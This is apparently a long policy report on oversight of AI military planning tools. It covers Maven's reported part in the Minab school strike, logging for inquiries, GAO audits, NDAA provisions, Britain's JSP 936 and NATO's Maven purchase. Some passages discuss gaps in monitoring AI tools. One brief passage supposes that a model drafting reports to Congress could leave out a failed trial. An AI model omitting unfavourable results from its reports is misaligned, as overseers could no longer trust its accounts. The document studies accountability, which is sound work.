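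Accounts of AI's part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, have changed. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed people rather than AI, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the internal review who said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM personnel had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. The two accounts are compatible, since people could have left an error in the record that Maven then passed on.

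It isn't publicly established that Claude, as opposed to the rest of Maven, had any part in listing the school. Nor does anyone know whether a staff without Maven would have caught the mistake. In 1999, before Maven existed, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. But Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and with more time someone might have looked at a photograph and caught the mistake.

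The reports also differ on warnings. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the target-development platform did carry alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". The platform may have shown that the record was old without detecting that the building had changed, or the sources may mean different systems. This is one of the most important points for the inquiry to settle, because a missing warning would point to the people who designed and bought the system, while an ignored one would point to those who used it and set the pace.

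Lawyers don't agree on how to classify the strike. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Just Security, writing when only the preliminary findings were known, thought that a war crimes case was unlikely to succeed without evidence of intent and that a dereliction of duty case was more realistic. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than proof at trial, so both could be right. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues more simply that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This seems to me the strongest legal objection, because it doesn't depend on what anyone intended or on whether AI played a part.

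The Yeshiva World reports that CENTCOM, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the official database. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The changes don't disprove either claim, but they took less than seven months, which makes it harder to argue that such checks weren't feasible before the war.

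### Whether approvers understand the plan and can refuse it

Defenders of human approval can point out that commanders have never understood every detail of a plan. They rely on intelligence officers, lawyers and planners who know their own parts of it. But Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that a group of planners with varied expertise has built-in checks and balances, whereas it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reached its answer. He was discussing a House proposal to extend the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive to planning tools.

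Clark's worry is reasonable for a complicated plan, but the reported problem at Minab was simpler. The reason for recommending the site was easy to understand, since the record listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The approvers needed the date of the record and a recent photograph, not an explanation of how a model worked. Any planning tool could display the date and photograph beside each recommendation.

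Adding more approvers helps only if they have different information. If four reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten, and they work independently from separate sources, all four will miss only about one in 10,000. But if they all read the same wrong record, they may all miss the error every time. American doctrine puts a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process, but, as Just Security observes, a legal review based on the old record would not have found the error.

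The military argues that commanders can remove any target from a list and that lawyers can object. Critics answer that this authority means little if nobody uses it. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer too much, a form of automation bias. Responsible Statecraft cites reporting by +972 Magazine that approval in one case was reduced to a few seconds of rubber-stamping. Staff whose job is to object can help, but Erfan says in Bloomberg that CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school.

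A low rejection rate can't settle the argument, because if reviewers remove three targets out of 1,000, the list may be excellent or they may not have looked. A headquarters could find out by giving a random sample of 100 approved targets to a separate team with fresh photographs and no time limit. If that team found five mistakes, the full list would probably contain dozens. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

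### How responsibility spreads

After the shelling of the clinic, nearly everyone has a defence. The commander trusted the developer, tester, doctrine writer, trainer and buyer. The developer says the Army supplied the data. The tester tested the tool on a hundred orders but no outdated records. The doctrine writer told staffs to check AI drafts against the original order, which didn't mention the clinic. The trainer had two hours and spent them on prompts, and the buyer wrote a requirement for speed.

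The developer's defence is fair for the data but not for a screen that hides the record's age. The buyer's defence is weak because buyers decide which features a vendor has to supply. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

One person's responsibility for a plan doesn't reduce another's, so finding the buyer at fault doesn't make the commander less responsible. Just Security makes the same point about Minab, saying that targeting officers, lawyers and the approving commander share the duty to verify a target, even when another agency supplies the record.

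If an inquiry punishes only the captain, the next one will have the same tool and the same database, but nobody has to explain anything if it blames only "the system". An inquiry could more easily avoid both problems if the Army assigned responsibility for each check before using the tool. For example, the intelligence agency could be responsible for dating its records, the vendor for displaying the dates and the battalion for getting a recent photograph of any building in a town. Investigators could then ask who had failed to do a job they knew was theirs.

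### Records that would let an inquiry trace a decision

AI could improve accountability most by improving records. When a staff debates a plan over a map, hardly anyone writes down the options it rejects, but software can automatically save every question and answer.

The Pentagon's past use of AI has left much less of a record than that. The Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI was used in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Maven's role became public only years later, according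 to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians. The rise in deaths in the headline doesn't show that Maven increased harm either, since deaths also depend on the number and location of strikes.

Kreps argues that without logs, commanders can't diagnose mistakes or learn from them. She wants the log of every AI-assisted recommendation to include the time, model version, confidence thresholds and supporting evidence. An inquiry into the clinic would also need the prompts, the rejected options and the reviewers' reasons.

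| Record | What it could tell the inquiry |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the same version would list the clinic again |
| Prompt and source documents | Whether the captain asked for confirmed military sites, and how old the record was |
| Confidence thresholds and warnings | Whether the tool flagged the record, and who dismissed the warning |
| Rejected options | Whether the staff considered a safer target or a smaller weapon |
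| Reviewer's name, time spent and reasons | Whether anyone looked at a photograph before approving |
| Later edits and final approval | Whether a person added the building after the tool had left it out |

Most of this would take officers no time. They would have to write only the reasons, and at a minute per target, 1,000 targets would take each of 20 reviewers 50 minutes. Some officers would write defensively or paste in the same sentence every time, but from a thousand identical reasons the inquiry could at least tell that the review had been a formality. The logs would be valuable to an enemy, so the military would have to keep many of them secret, but it should do this by restricting who reads them rather than by deleting them.

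Investigators shouldn't rely on a model's explanation of its answer, because the explanation may not reflect how the model reached that answer. A better method is to rerun the saved prompt many times on the same version of the model. If the clinic appeared in 90 of 100 runs, the error was predictable; if it appeared in two, the captain was unlucky but had the same duty to check. This method works only if the vendor keeps old versions. The Pentagon, which wants new models within 30 days of release, would have to require that in its contracts.

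With records like these, the Minab investigators could establish whether a warning appeared, who saw it and how long anyone spent reviewing the site. They still couldn't tell whether a staff working without Maven would have spared the school. To find that out, the Pentagon would have to give old target files with known mistakes to some staffs that use Maven and some that don't, and count how many mistakes each group catches.

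## Who oversees the process, and what they cannot see

An inquiry like the one into the Minab strike begins after people have died, but oversight can begin much earlier. Oversight is the power of someone outside a decision to see it, question it and have it changed. Many bodies have only part of that power. Suppose a brigade is about to adopt a planning tool that leaves tasks out of orders. Anyone who can read the test results can see the fault, and anyone officials are required to answer can ask why they accepted it. But the brigade will still get the tool unless someone stops it by refusing approval, withholding the money or winning a court order.

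### Who can see, question and stop

The Pentagon's AI office can see more of the process than any other overseer. It compiles the department's list of AI uses, writes policy for them and can ask the services about their systems. But it also runs Maven, so it can't act as an outside check on that system.

The inspector general audits the department from within. Under the Inspector General Act, the defense secretary can block an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans if the secretary decides national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress. A real war plan drafted with AI could easily fall under this rule. The inspector general also can recommend changes but can't order them. For example, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that the department and GAO,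 Congress's audit office, agree on procedures for requests involving highly sensitive information. The official responsible accepted the recommendation, and the inspector general kept it open until auditors could verify a change.

GAO has a legal right to most government records and can question officials, but after an audit it can only recommend changes. The website Legis1 reports that in July 2026 the department had 1,567 open GAO recommendations, including 53 that GAO considered a priority. The department had implemented 17 of the 79 recommendations on the previous year's priority list. Some recommendations take years to carry out, so an open one doesn't prove neglect. GAO has more power when a company challenges a contract, because under the Competition in Contracting Act a timely protest normally pauses the purchase while GAO considers it.

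Courts can stop the Pentagon only when somebody with a legal grievance sues. Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. On 13 October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A captain who thinks a planning tool is unreliable would struggle to bring a case, and a judge is unlikely to rule on whether a staff's plans have improved, so courts will mostly hear disputes about contracts.

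Journalists and researchers can't stop any part of the process, and they see only what officials publish, release or leak. They can still matter a great deal, as the leaks about Maven's part in the Minab strike showed. Formal requests for information are much slower than leaks. The wait for part of Van Riper's report on Millennium Challenge lasted eleven years.

Congress can demand documents, call witnesses, change the law and refuse funding, but its members have to divide their attention among thousands of programmes.

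### GAO's report of 14 October 2026

The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". The approach is also supposed to speed up adoption, since people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. In 2020 the department adopted ethical principles for AI, and in 2021 it added six tenets for applying them. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks, officially called "lines of effort". The AI office provides guidance, and the services and agencies carry out their assigned tasks.

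A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill called for GAO to review progress on this. In the two-year review, *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO found that the AI office had problems with staffing and coordination.

In April 2026, the AI office's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished. A 2023 memo had authorised ten posts for the work, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026, as Oliverio reports. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. By then the department had counted 378 AI uses. The services and agencies are supposed to do much of the checking themselves, but the office's three staff have to help anyone who gets stuck.

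The Responsible AI Working Council, the permanent working-level forum since May 2021, was meant to let the department's parts help each other, but it didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including a toolkit for generative AI, had taken priority. Bot Mutiny reports that four components ran into problems during the gap that they thought the council could have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force found it hard to get other components' practices while building its own governance system.

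The council still had no charter when GAO reported, so nobody had defined its duties or how often it should meet. GAO warned that the council could lapse again. A charter would make a lapse easier to notice, though it can't make busy officials attend. If it required a meeting every three months, for example, an outsider could ask questions after the first missed meeting.

### Ten AI uses

GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI use each. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO updated its summaries of the cases until March 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

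| Question about the selected AI use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had one or had begun to set one up |
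| Does guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

More components had started creating an oversight body than had started describing what oversight would involve. A component can set up a committee before anyone has decided what it should review or what would lead it to shut down a tool.

GAO warns that these ten cases can't represent the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random from the 378 uses, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The answers also came from the components themselves. No regional command took part, so the survey didn't cover CENTCOM's use of Maven. GAO's examples of AI uses include target recognition and AI agents, so the survey is only indirect evidence about planning tools.

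Two of the comments matter more for planning than the totals. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, where a staff would write most real war plans. An Air Force respondent said that there was too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. If that is common, even an official with every clearance and a legal right to government files may be unable to find out why a model drops tasks, because the government doesn't have that information.

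GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and address the office's shortage of Responsible AI staff. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email, and EconoTimes notes that GAO gave no date for completing them. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI, which were still open in May 2026. Some of these concern the workforce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, which makes it hard to say how many more people it needs.

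### Why finished tasks don't show that a system is trustworthy

Even if the Pentagon finished the other 29 tasks, nobody would know whether its planning tools had improved. One of the first tasks completed was for components to name people to lead their work on Responsible AI. That was a sensible start, but naming a leader does not by itself change how often a planning tool makes mistakes such as dropping a task.

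A simple count also treats every task as equally important. Suppose one department finishes 60 of the 64 tasks but never sets up a way to monitor its tools in use. Another finishes 35, including monitoring, and finds a serious fault within a month. The first would score 94% and the second 55%, yet a battalion would be safer with the second department's tools. A department could also score low because its general guidance was unfinished, even though a careful programme office had tested its own tool thoroughly.

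The meaning of the tasks has also changed. The plan was written in 2022, before staffs began using language models to draft orders. GAO notes that under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The AI office could complete every task in the 2022 plan and still have to work out what "responsible" now requires.

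Closed recommendations can mislead in the same way. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The Pentagon produced a plan, merged parts of the platform into another system and later stopped supporting it in favour of alternatives. GAO reasonably marked the recommendation as implemented, because the alternatives met the same need. But someone who saw only the number of implemented recommendations might think the platform had succeeded.

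An overseer would find evidence about a particular planning tool more useful than the count of 64. That evidence would include how many tasks the tool misses, who records the misses and who can withdraw the tool. GAO's question about monitoring is closer to what an overseer needs, because a staff that can't say whether anyone will monitor a tool after it enters service probably can't give its error rate either.

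### The AI office's new place and new name

The head of the AI office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. In August 2025 the department placed the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. A warning from the office that a popular tool is failing now has to pass through Michael before it reaches the deputy secretary. Michael's office also runs the board that can waive testing rules.

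There is a reasonable case for moving the AI office under the research office. The research office employs engineers who understand AI, and daily contact with them could help the AI office more than reporting directly to a busy deputy secretary. There is no public evidence that a warning has been suppressed under the new arrangement, but an outsider would find it hard to tell, because a warning that the under secretary did not pass on would leave no public trace.

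The reorganisation has also delayed guidance on who is responsible for what when different parts of the department work together on AI. GAO recommended this guidance in 2022, and the Pentagon agreed to provide it. The AI office issued a charter for itself in November 2024, but it had not yet published the directive on other organisations' roles when the reorganisation came. Officials then had to revise the charter too. In August 2026 they told GAO that they expected to finish by April 2027.

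On 13 November 2026, the Department of War renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Cameron Stanley, the head of the office, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". According to the announcement, existing programmes would continue without interruption. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. Vincent explains that the change doesn't alter existing rules or mark a new technical achievement.

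The new website is a bigger problem for overseers than the name. By late November its leadership page listed only Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes, though earlier versions had named other officials. Pentagon spokespersons did not give Vincent an updated account of the office's structure. Savan Kong, a former senior Pentagon official, told her that reorganising is normal but that the identity of Maven's director "isn't a minor detail". The site was still changing, so the missing information may return.

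Publicly naming who runs Maven would tell a brigade who can fix the fault if Maven's assistant keeps dropping tasks. It would also give reporters and outside researchers someone to question, whereas an anonymous office can refer them to a spokesperson. Publishing the name would not make the tool accurate, and the department may have told Congress who runs Maven.

### What Congress ordered for 2026

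Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, which sets defence policy and authorises spending. The act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists many of them, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, analyse several in detail. These are the ones most relevant to oversight:

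| Section | What it requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | An unclassified notice to the defence committees of each waiver of the autonomous-weapons directive, with reasons | Within 30 days of the waiver |
| 1507 | A certification to Congress before the secretary eliminates certain cyber teams that support operational testing | Before the cut |
| 1509 | A framework for guiding and measuring the project to link command systems across the force | Limits on funds until delivery |
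| 1513 | Security requirements for AI suppliers | Status update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | A team to set standards for assessing AI models | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |
| 1534 | A task force on isolated computing environments for AI trials and training | Task force by 1 April 2026, briefing by 1 August |
| 1535 | A senior committee on advanced AI | Committee by 1 April 2026, report by 31 January 2027 |

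Section 1533 matters most for planning tools. The standards it requires must cover performance, testing and compliance with the department's ethical principles, but Congress didn't set a minimum score, so the department can still set a low one. The head of the AI office leads the team responsible, so the office will help write the standard for judging Maven.

The timetable is slow for this technology. If companies release a new model every two months, about twelve will appear between the act's passage and the first assessment deadline. An assessment of the model in service in January 2028 would reveal little about the eleven before it.

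The duty to assess applies to "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year. Maven and GenAI.mil easily qualify. A specialised tool for the plans cells of a few divisions might not, even though its mistakes could affect tens of thousands of soldiers. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and want Congress to ask how the department will assess them. Counting the people a tool's output affects, as well as its users, would close part of this gap.

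Section 1535 has a different weakness. The committee on advanced AI has to meet only once every three months, and the act gives it no staff or budget of its own. Its members are senior officials who may delegate the work to people with less authority. By the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, although the act didn't require the Pentagon to announce it. In March, Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth to ask for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. Banks can't create the committee himself, but officials know from his letter that somebody will notice if they don't.

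Most of these provisions let Congress see information or question officials. Section 1509 goes further by limiting money for the project to link command systems until the department delivers its framework. This gives officials a strong incentive to deliver the document, but committee staff still have to judge whether the measures in it are meaningful.

Intelligence agencies have separate duties under the same act. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for their common AI uses, and Lawfare reports that section 6602 requires them to track the safety, accountability and lawfulness of their systems. These sections could cover the image-recognition side of Maven, which an intelligence agency runs, but they don't apply to an Army brigade.

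The White House has removed one standard that overseers could have used. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) explains that the Biden administration's memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified others as high-impact and set minimum steps for managing their risks. Trump's replacement, NSPM-11, has no such framework. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects to the change on rights grounds. The change also makes auditing harder, because an auditor can report a skipped step as a violation only if a rule requires that step.

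### The 2027 act

The act for fiscal 2027 was nearly complete in early December but not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, based on the bill it had reported in June and the one the House had passed in July. The House released a version the same day, and some disagreements remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

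Section 212 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers the deputy directors of the Pentagon's independent test office and access to the office's annual reports. Section 218 covers an alternative route for testing designated programmes, and section 234 creates a pilot programme for tools that automatically manage data security in AI systems.

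The earlier bills went further into AI policy. The Senate committee wanted rules for autonomous weapons and military AI that stressed human judgement and responsibility, but it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of both (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House bill called for procedures to identify the commanders who authorise, supervise and end the use of force involving AI. Such a rule would have helped the inquiry into the imaginary clinic, because the Army would already have had to settle, at least in part, who was responsible.

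A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (section 1501), a framework for deploying new models rapidly (section 1512) and a policy update (section 1513). If an "incident" included a task missing from an AI-drafted order, the programme could supply some of the reports that brigades don't have to file. But the draft put the programme under cybersecurity, which suggests that it was meant mainly for attacks and software flaws.

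Congress can also apply pressure less formally. War on the Rocks notes that the Senate bill would restrict some officials' travel until they met prescribed objectives. This is a mild way to enforce a deadline without taking money from a tool that soldiers may need.

### The case against more scrutiny

Officers and officials have good reasons to be wary of outside checks. Answering auditors' questions leaves staff less time to plan or fix software. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* quotes Michael's estimate that one annual report to Congress would normally take 200 hours of staff time. Audits can also arrive too late to help. GAO ran its survey in the summer of 2025 and published it in October 2026. In between, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil and issued a new AI strategy.

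Secrecy is a more serious concern. If an auditor revealed that a planning model tends to overlook fords, an enemy would look for fords to use. Facts that are harmless alone, such as a model's version and which headquarters uses it, could help an attacker when combined. Fear of publicity might also discourage a brigade from recording its mistakes, and then nobody would learn from them.

The argument about delay is weak for audits and reports. Two hundred hours is five weeks of work for one person, which is little time to spend checking a system whose contracts can run to more than a billion dollars. GAO's audits can't hold up a purchase, and this one didn't visibly slow the Pentagon down. The number of Maven users doubled during the review. The argument is stronger against a power to stop a program by withholding money, which can keep a useful tool from the people who need it.

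Michael thinks AI could cut the 200 hours to five, but that could make the report less reliable. A model might leave out a failed trial, just as it leaves tasks out of an order, and committee staff who don't have the original files couldn't tell. Some of the 195 hours saved should go to checking the draft against the original files.

The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit what overseers publish, but a much weaker reason to keep information from overseers with security clearances. GAO issued its 2022 findings first in a sensitive report and a month later in a public version without the sensitive details. Section 1061 similarly allows an unclassified notice of a waiver with a classified annex if necessary. For planning tools, cleared auditors could read the full list of a model's weaknesses. A public report could be limited to the number of staffs in a trial, the scoring rule, and whether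 anyone monitors the tool in use, since those details would not help an enemy in battle.

Too much secrecy can also keep information from the Pentagon's own managers. In 2022, GAO found that the department's inventory of its AI activities left out classified ones, though officials said they would address this later. A manager who relied on that inventory would not have known that a classified planning tool existed or needed checking.

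### The handovers and their gaps

Oversight is weakest where a result passes from one group to another, because each group can assume that the one before it checked the result. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recognises part of this problem, criticising the "slow and incomplete application of lessons" from modern battlefields in American training and doctrine. The criticism isn't specific to AI trials, but their lessons have to go through much the same process.

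In the table, a documented gap is one that a rule, an audit or a published account shows directly. An inferred gap is a likely consequence that nobody appears to have measured.

| Handover | Who decides | Who can check independently | Evidence that reaches them | Documented gap | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial to lesson | The unit or the trial's organisers, then the lessons centre | Visiting observers, GAO and the inspector general | Reports that units choose to file, and public accounts | Army brigades have no standing duty to report, and public accounts of DASH 3 omit the sample size | Failed trials probably go unreported more often than successes |
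| Lesson to doctrine | Army doctrine writers, or the chairman for joint doctrine | Other services and commands during review, and Congress | Lessons, professional advice and observed practice | The Senate Appropriations Committee finds the use of battlefield lessons slow and incomplete, and joint rules don't require a controlled trial | Leaders' enthusiasm may count for more than weak results |
| Doctrine to classroom | The colleges, under the chairman's policy and the secretary's orders | The Joint Staff, and other schools that repeat a trial | Annual and biennial reports on student outcomes | The Army hasn't reported a test of whether students in its AI wargame could spot a model's errors | Colleges may spread a method before anyone outside has confirmed that it works |
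| Trial to contract | Purchasing officials, and for Maven the deputy secretary | GAO, the inspector general, Congress, and courts if a company sues | Contract files, usage figures and vendors' data | GAO found no requirement to collect lessons from AI purchases | Buyers may mistake popularity for better plans |
| Contract to use | Commanders and the AI office | The test office for programmes on its list, GAO, and Congress through briefings | Benchmarks, complaints and exercise results | Three of ten respondents told GAO they didn't know whether anyone would monitor outputs, and the Marine Corps lacked Responsible AI tools for classified work | Missing tasks may go unrecorded because nobody notices them |

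## How other countries and international bodies govern military planning AI

Britain has a single rule that names AI planning tools and sets who must approve them, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI. Its examples of covered software include tools for developing courses of action (COAs), allocating tasks and planning logistics.

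The directive exempts common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, when the material they produce carries little risk. A captain can therefore use Copilot to tidy the minutes of a meeting without being subject to the directive, though it probably applies if the captain uses Copilot to draft an order to hold a bridge. The ministry relies on the captain to judge whether a use is exempt.

### Who signs off a British system

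Each use of AI needs one of five risk ratings, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
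| Moderate or minor | The Army, Navy or other organisation concerned, which can delegate the decision |

Teams rate the risk that remains once safeguards are "in place and working as intended". For a planning tool, the main safeguard is an officer who checks the draft, so the rating depends on how many errors the team assumes the officer will catch. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, one order in 400 goes out with such an error when the officer catches 95% of them, and one in 40 when the officer catches half. The Army could assume the 95% catch rate, rate the tool's risk as minor and approve it without asking anyone outside.

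The directive is stricter about testing. Teams must analyse and address any differences between the test environment and the real one, so a British team couldn't have ignored the unclassified approximations in DASH 3. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new, which should catch a release that drops fewer tasks but gets more travel times wrong.

The directive also requires teams to consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable when AI replaces human work. This points them towards the comparison that most planning trials lack. But few staffs have probably ever had a target for how many tasks they miss, and the directive doesn't tell teams to measure that number.

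JSP 936 separates what people "must" do from what they "should" do. It recommends, but does not require, that an expert check AI output that supports important or risky decisions, although this is one of the most useful safeguards for planning.

### The British rules in practice

The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools weren't ready. A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described progress as still "at a formative stage". Seventeen organisations, including the Army, had each named a senior officer for responsible AI, who submits a yearly statement of assurance backed by evidence that auditors can check. These officers make sure that procedures exist, but they don't test or certify systems. The ministry concluded that governance matches the level of AI activity, but it relied on the organisations' own statements,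 and only a summary of them is public.

Outsiders also can't see how teams are meant to arrive at a rating. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an ethics tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, says the risk assessment toolkit in part 2 of JSP 936 isn't public.

The directive requires documents made with AI to be labelled, and its own foreword carries such a label. But Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry keeps no central record of this use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. If a model turned out to misread its sources, officials would therefore have to search for the affected documents one at a time.

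Since April 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence has had a fast-track process for buying software and AI that aims to award contracts in three months, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). JSP 936 requires ongoing monitoring of a model's performance, but this requirement isn't yet a standard contract term. A vendor could therefore deliver a sound planning tool and replace its model six months later without having to give the ministry new evidence.

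CSIS also describes a promising pilot, the AI Model Arena, in which the ministry tests models before purchase on realistic missions, with varied inputs and hostile interference. The arena is not permanent and has no set process for getting its results to the people who monitor tools in service. A battalion might therefore never learn that the arena had found its model overlooks river fords.

In June 2026, Britain's defence leaders shifted the emphasis to speed in a letter to the whole department, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026). They promised to put AI into all major exercises, revise officer education and write a prioritised plan for doctrine and TTPs. The letter resembles Hegseth's January order but usefully adds that the exercises must include "structured capture of lessons for doctrine and capability". The leaders didn't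 ask for any staffs to work without AI, so even well-recorded lessons may lack a comparison.

It also promises a pipeline for moving "successful local experiments" into wide use. A way to share the results of failed experiments would also be useful, but the letter's call to move away from "scepticism and occasional use" won't encourage units to report disappointing results.

The ministry set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (RAID) at the same time. It has £100 million and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. Planning is one of its first priorities. The UK government's announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, says RAID has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls" but will work within strict policies and assurance processes. JSP 936 presumably still applies,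 although the announcement doesn't list the exemptions.

The UK Ministry of Defence's sources of outside advice on AI are also changing. Its ethics panel, set up in 2021, could question policy but had no decision-making power, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*. The government describes a new AI Expert Advisory Group as building on that panel. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group opposed to military AI, describes it as a replacement in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) and suspects that ethics will suffer. The new group is to include ethical as well as technical experts, so its membership and published minutes will be better evidence than its name of how much attention it gives to ethics.

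Drone Wars UK has also compiled a list of 26 British programmes that develop AI for warfighting. The ministry refused to give the group any details of three of them, all in the Royal Air Force.

### How NATO came to buy Maven

NATO has 32 members and few forces of its own, so its doctrine has to suit many armies. One of its two top commands, Allied Command Transformation, runs experiments and is responsible for the alliance's lessons-learned centre in Portugal and its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway. A finding from an exercise can go through the lessons procedure to the national experts who draft allied doctrine. The member states then ratify the text, and any of them can record a reservation. This process is slow, but it gives a sceptical ally a real chance to object.

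NATO bought the software much faster. Its technology agency, NCIA, finalised the purchase of a version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations on 25 March 2025, according to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO told DefenseScoop that the process took only six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the quickest purchases in its history. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that the command expected to start using Maven within 30 days and that NATO didn't disclose the price.

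NATO wrote its requirement before it bought Maven, as the textbook recommends. But American commands already used Maven heavily, and NATO plans with American headquarters, so it had a good reason to want the same system. Compatibility alone could justify the purchase, but it doesn't show that staffs plan better with Maven, and NATO didn't point to a trial of this in its announcements.

NATO was still learning what Maven could do after it had bought the system. In August 2025, staff at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway were training to use Maven so that they could build it into the exercises they direct, according to the centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). After two NATO headquarters had the system, Vice Admiral Morley told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

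### Winter Storm 2030

By November 2026, everyone in Allied Command Operations could use Maven. That month, NATO tested AI agents on it in a wargame in Britain that simulated a Russian attack in the far north. Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* (2026) describes an agent that recommended moving a radar aircraft higher and further back, away from a Russian bomber and destroyer and under the protection of a British warship.

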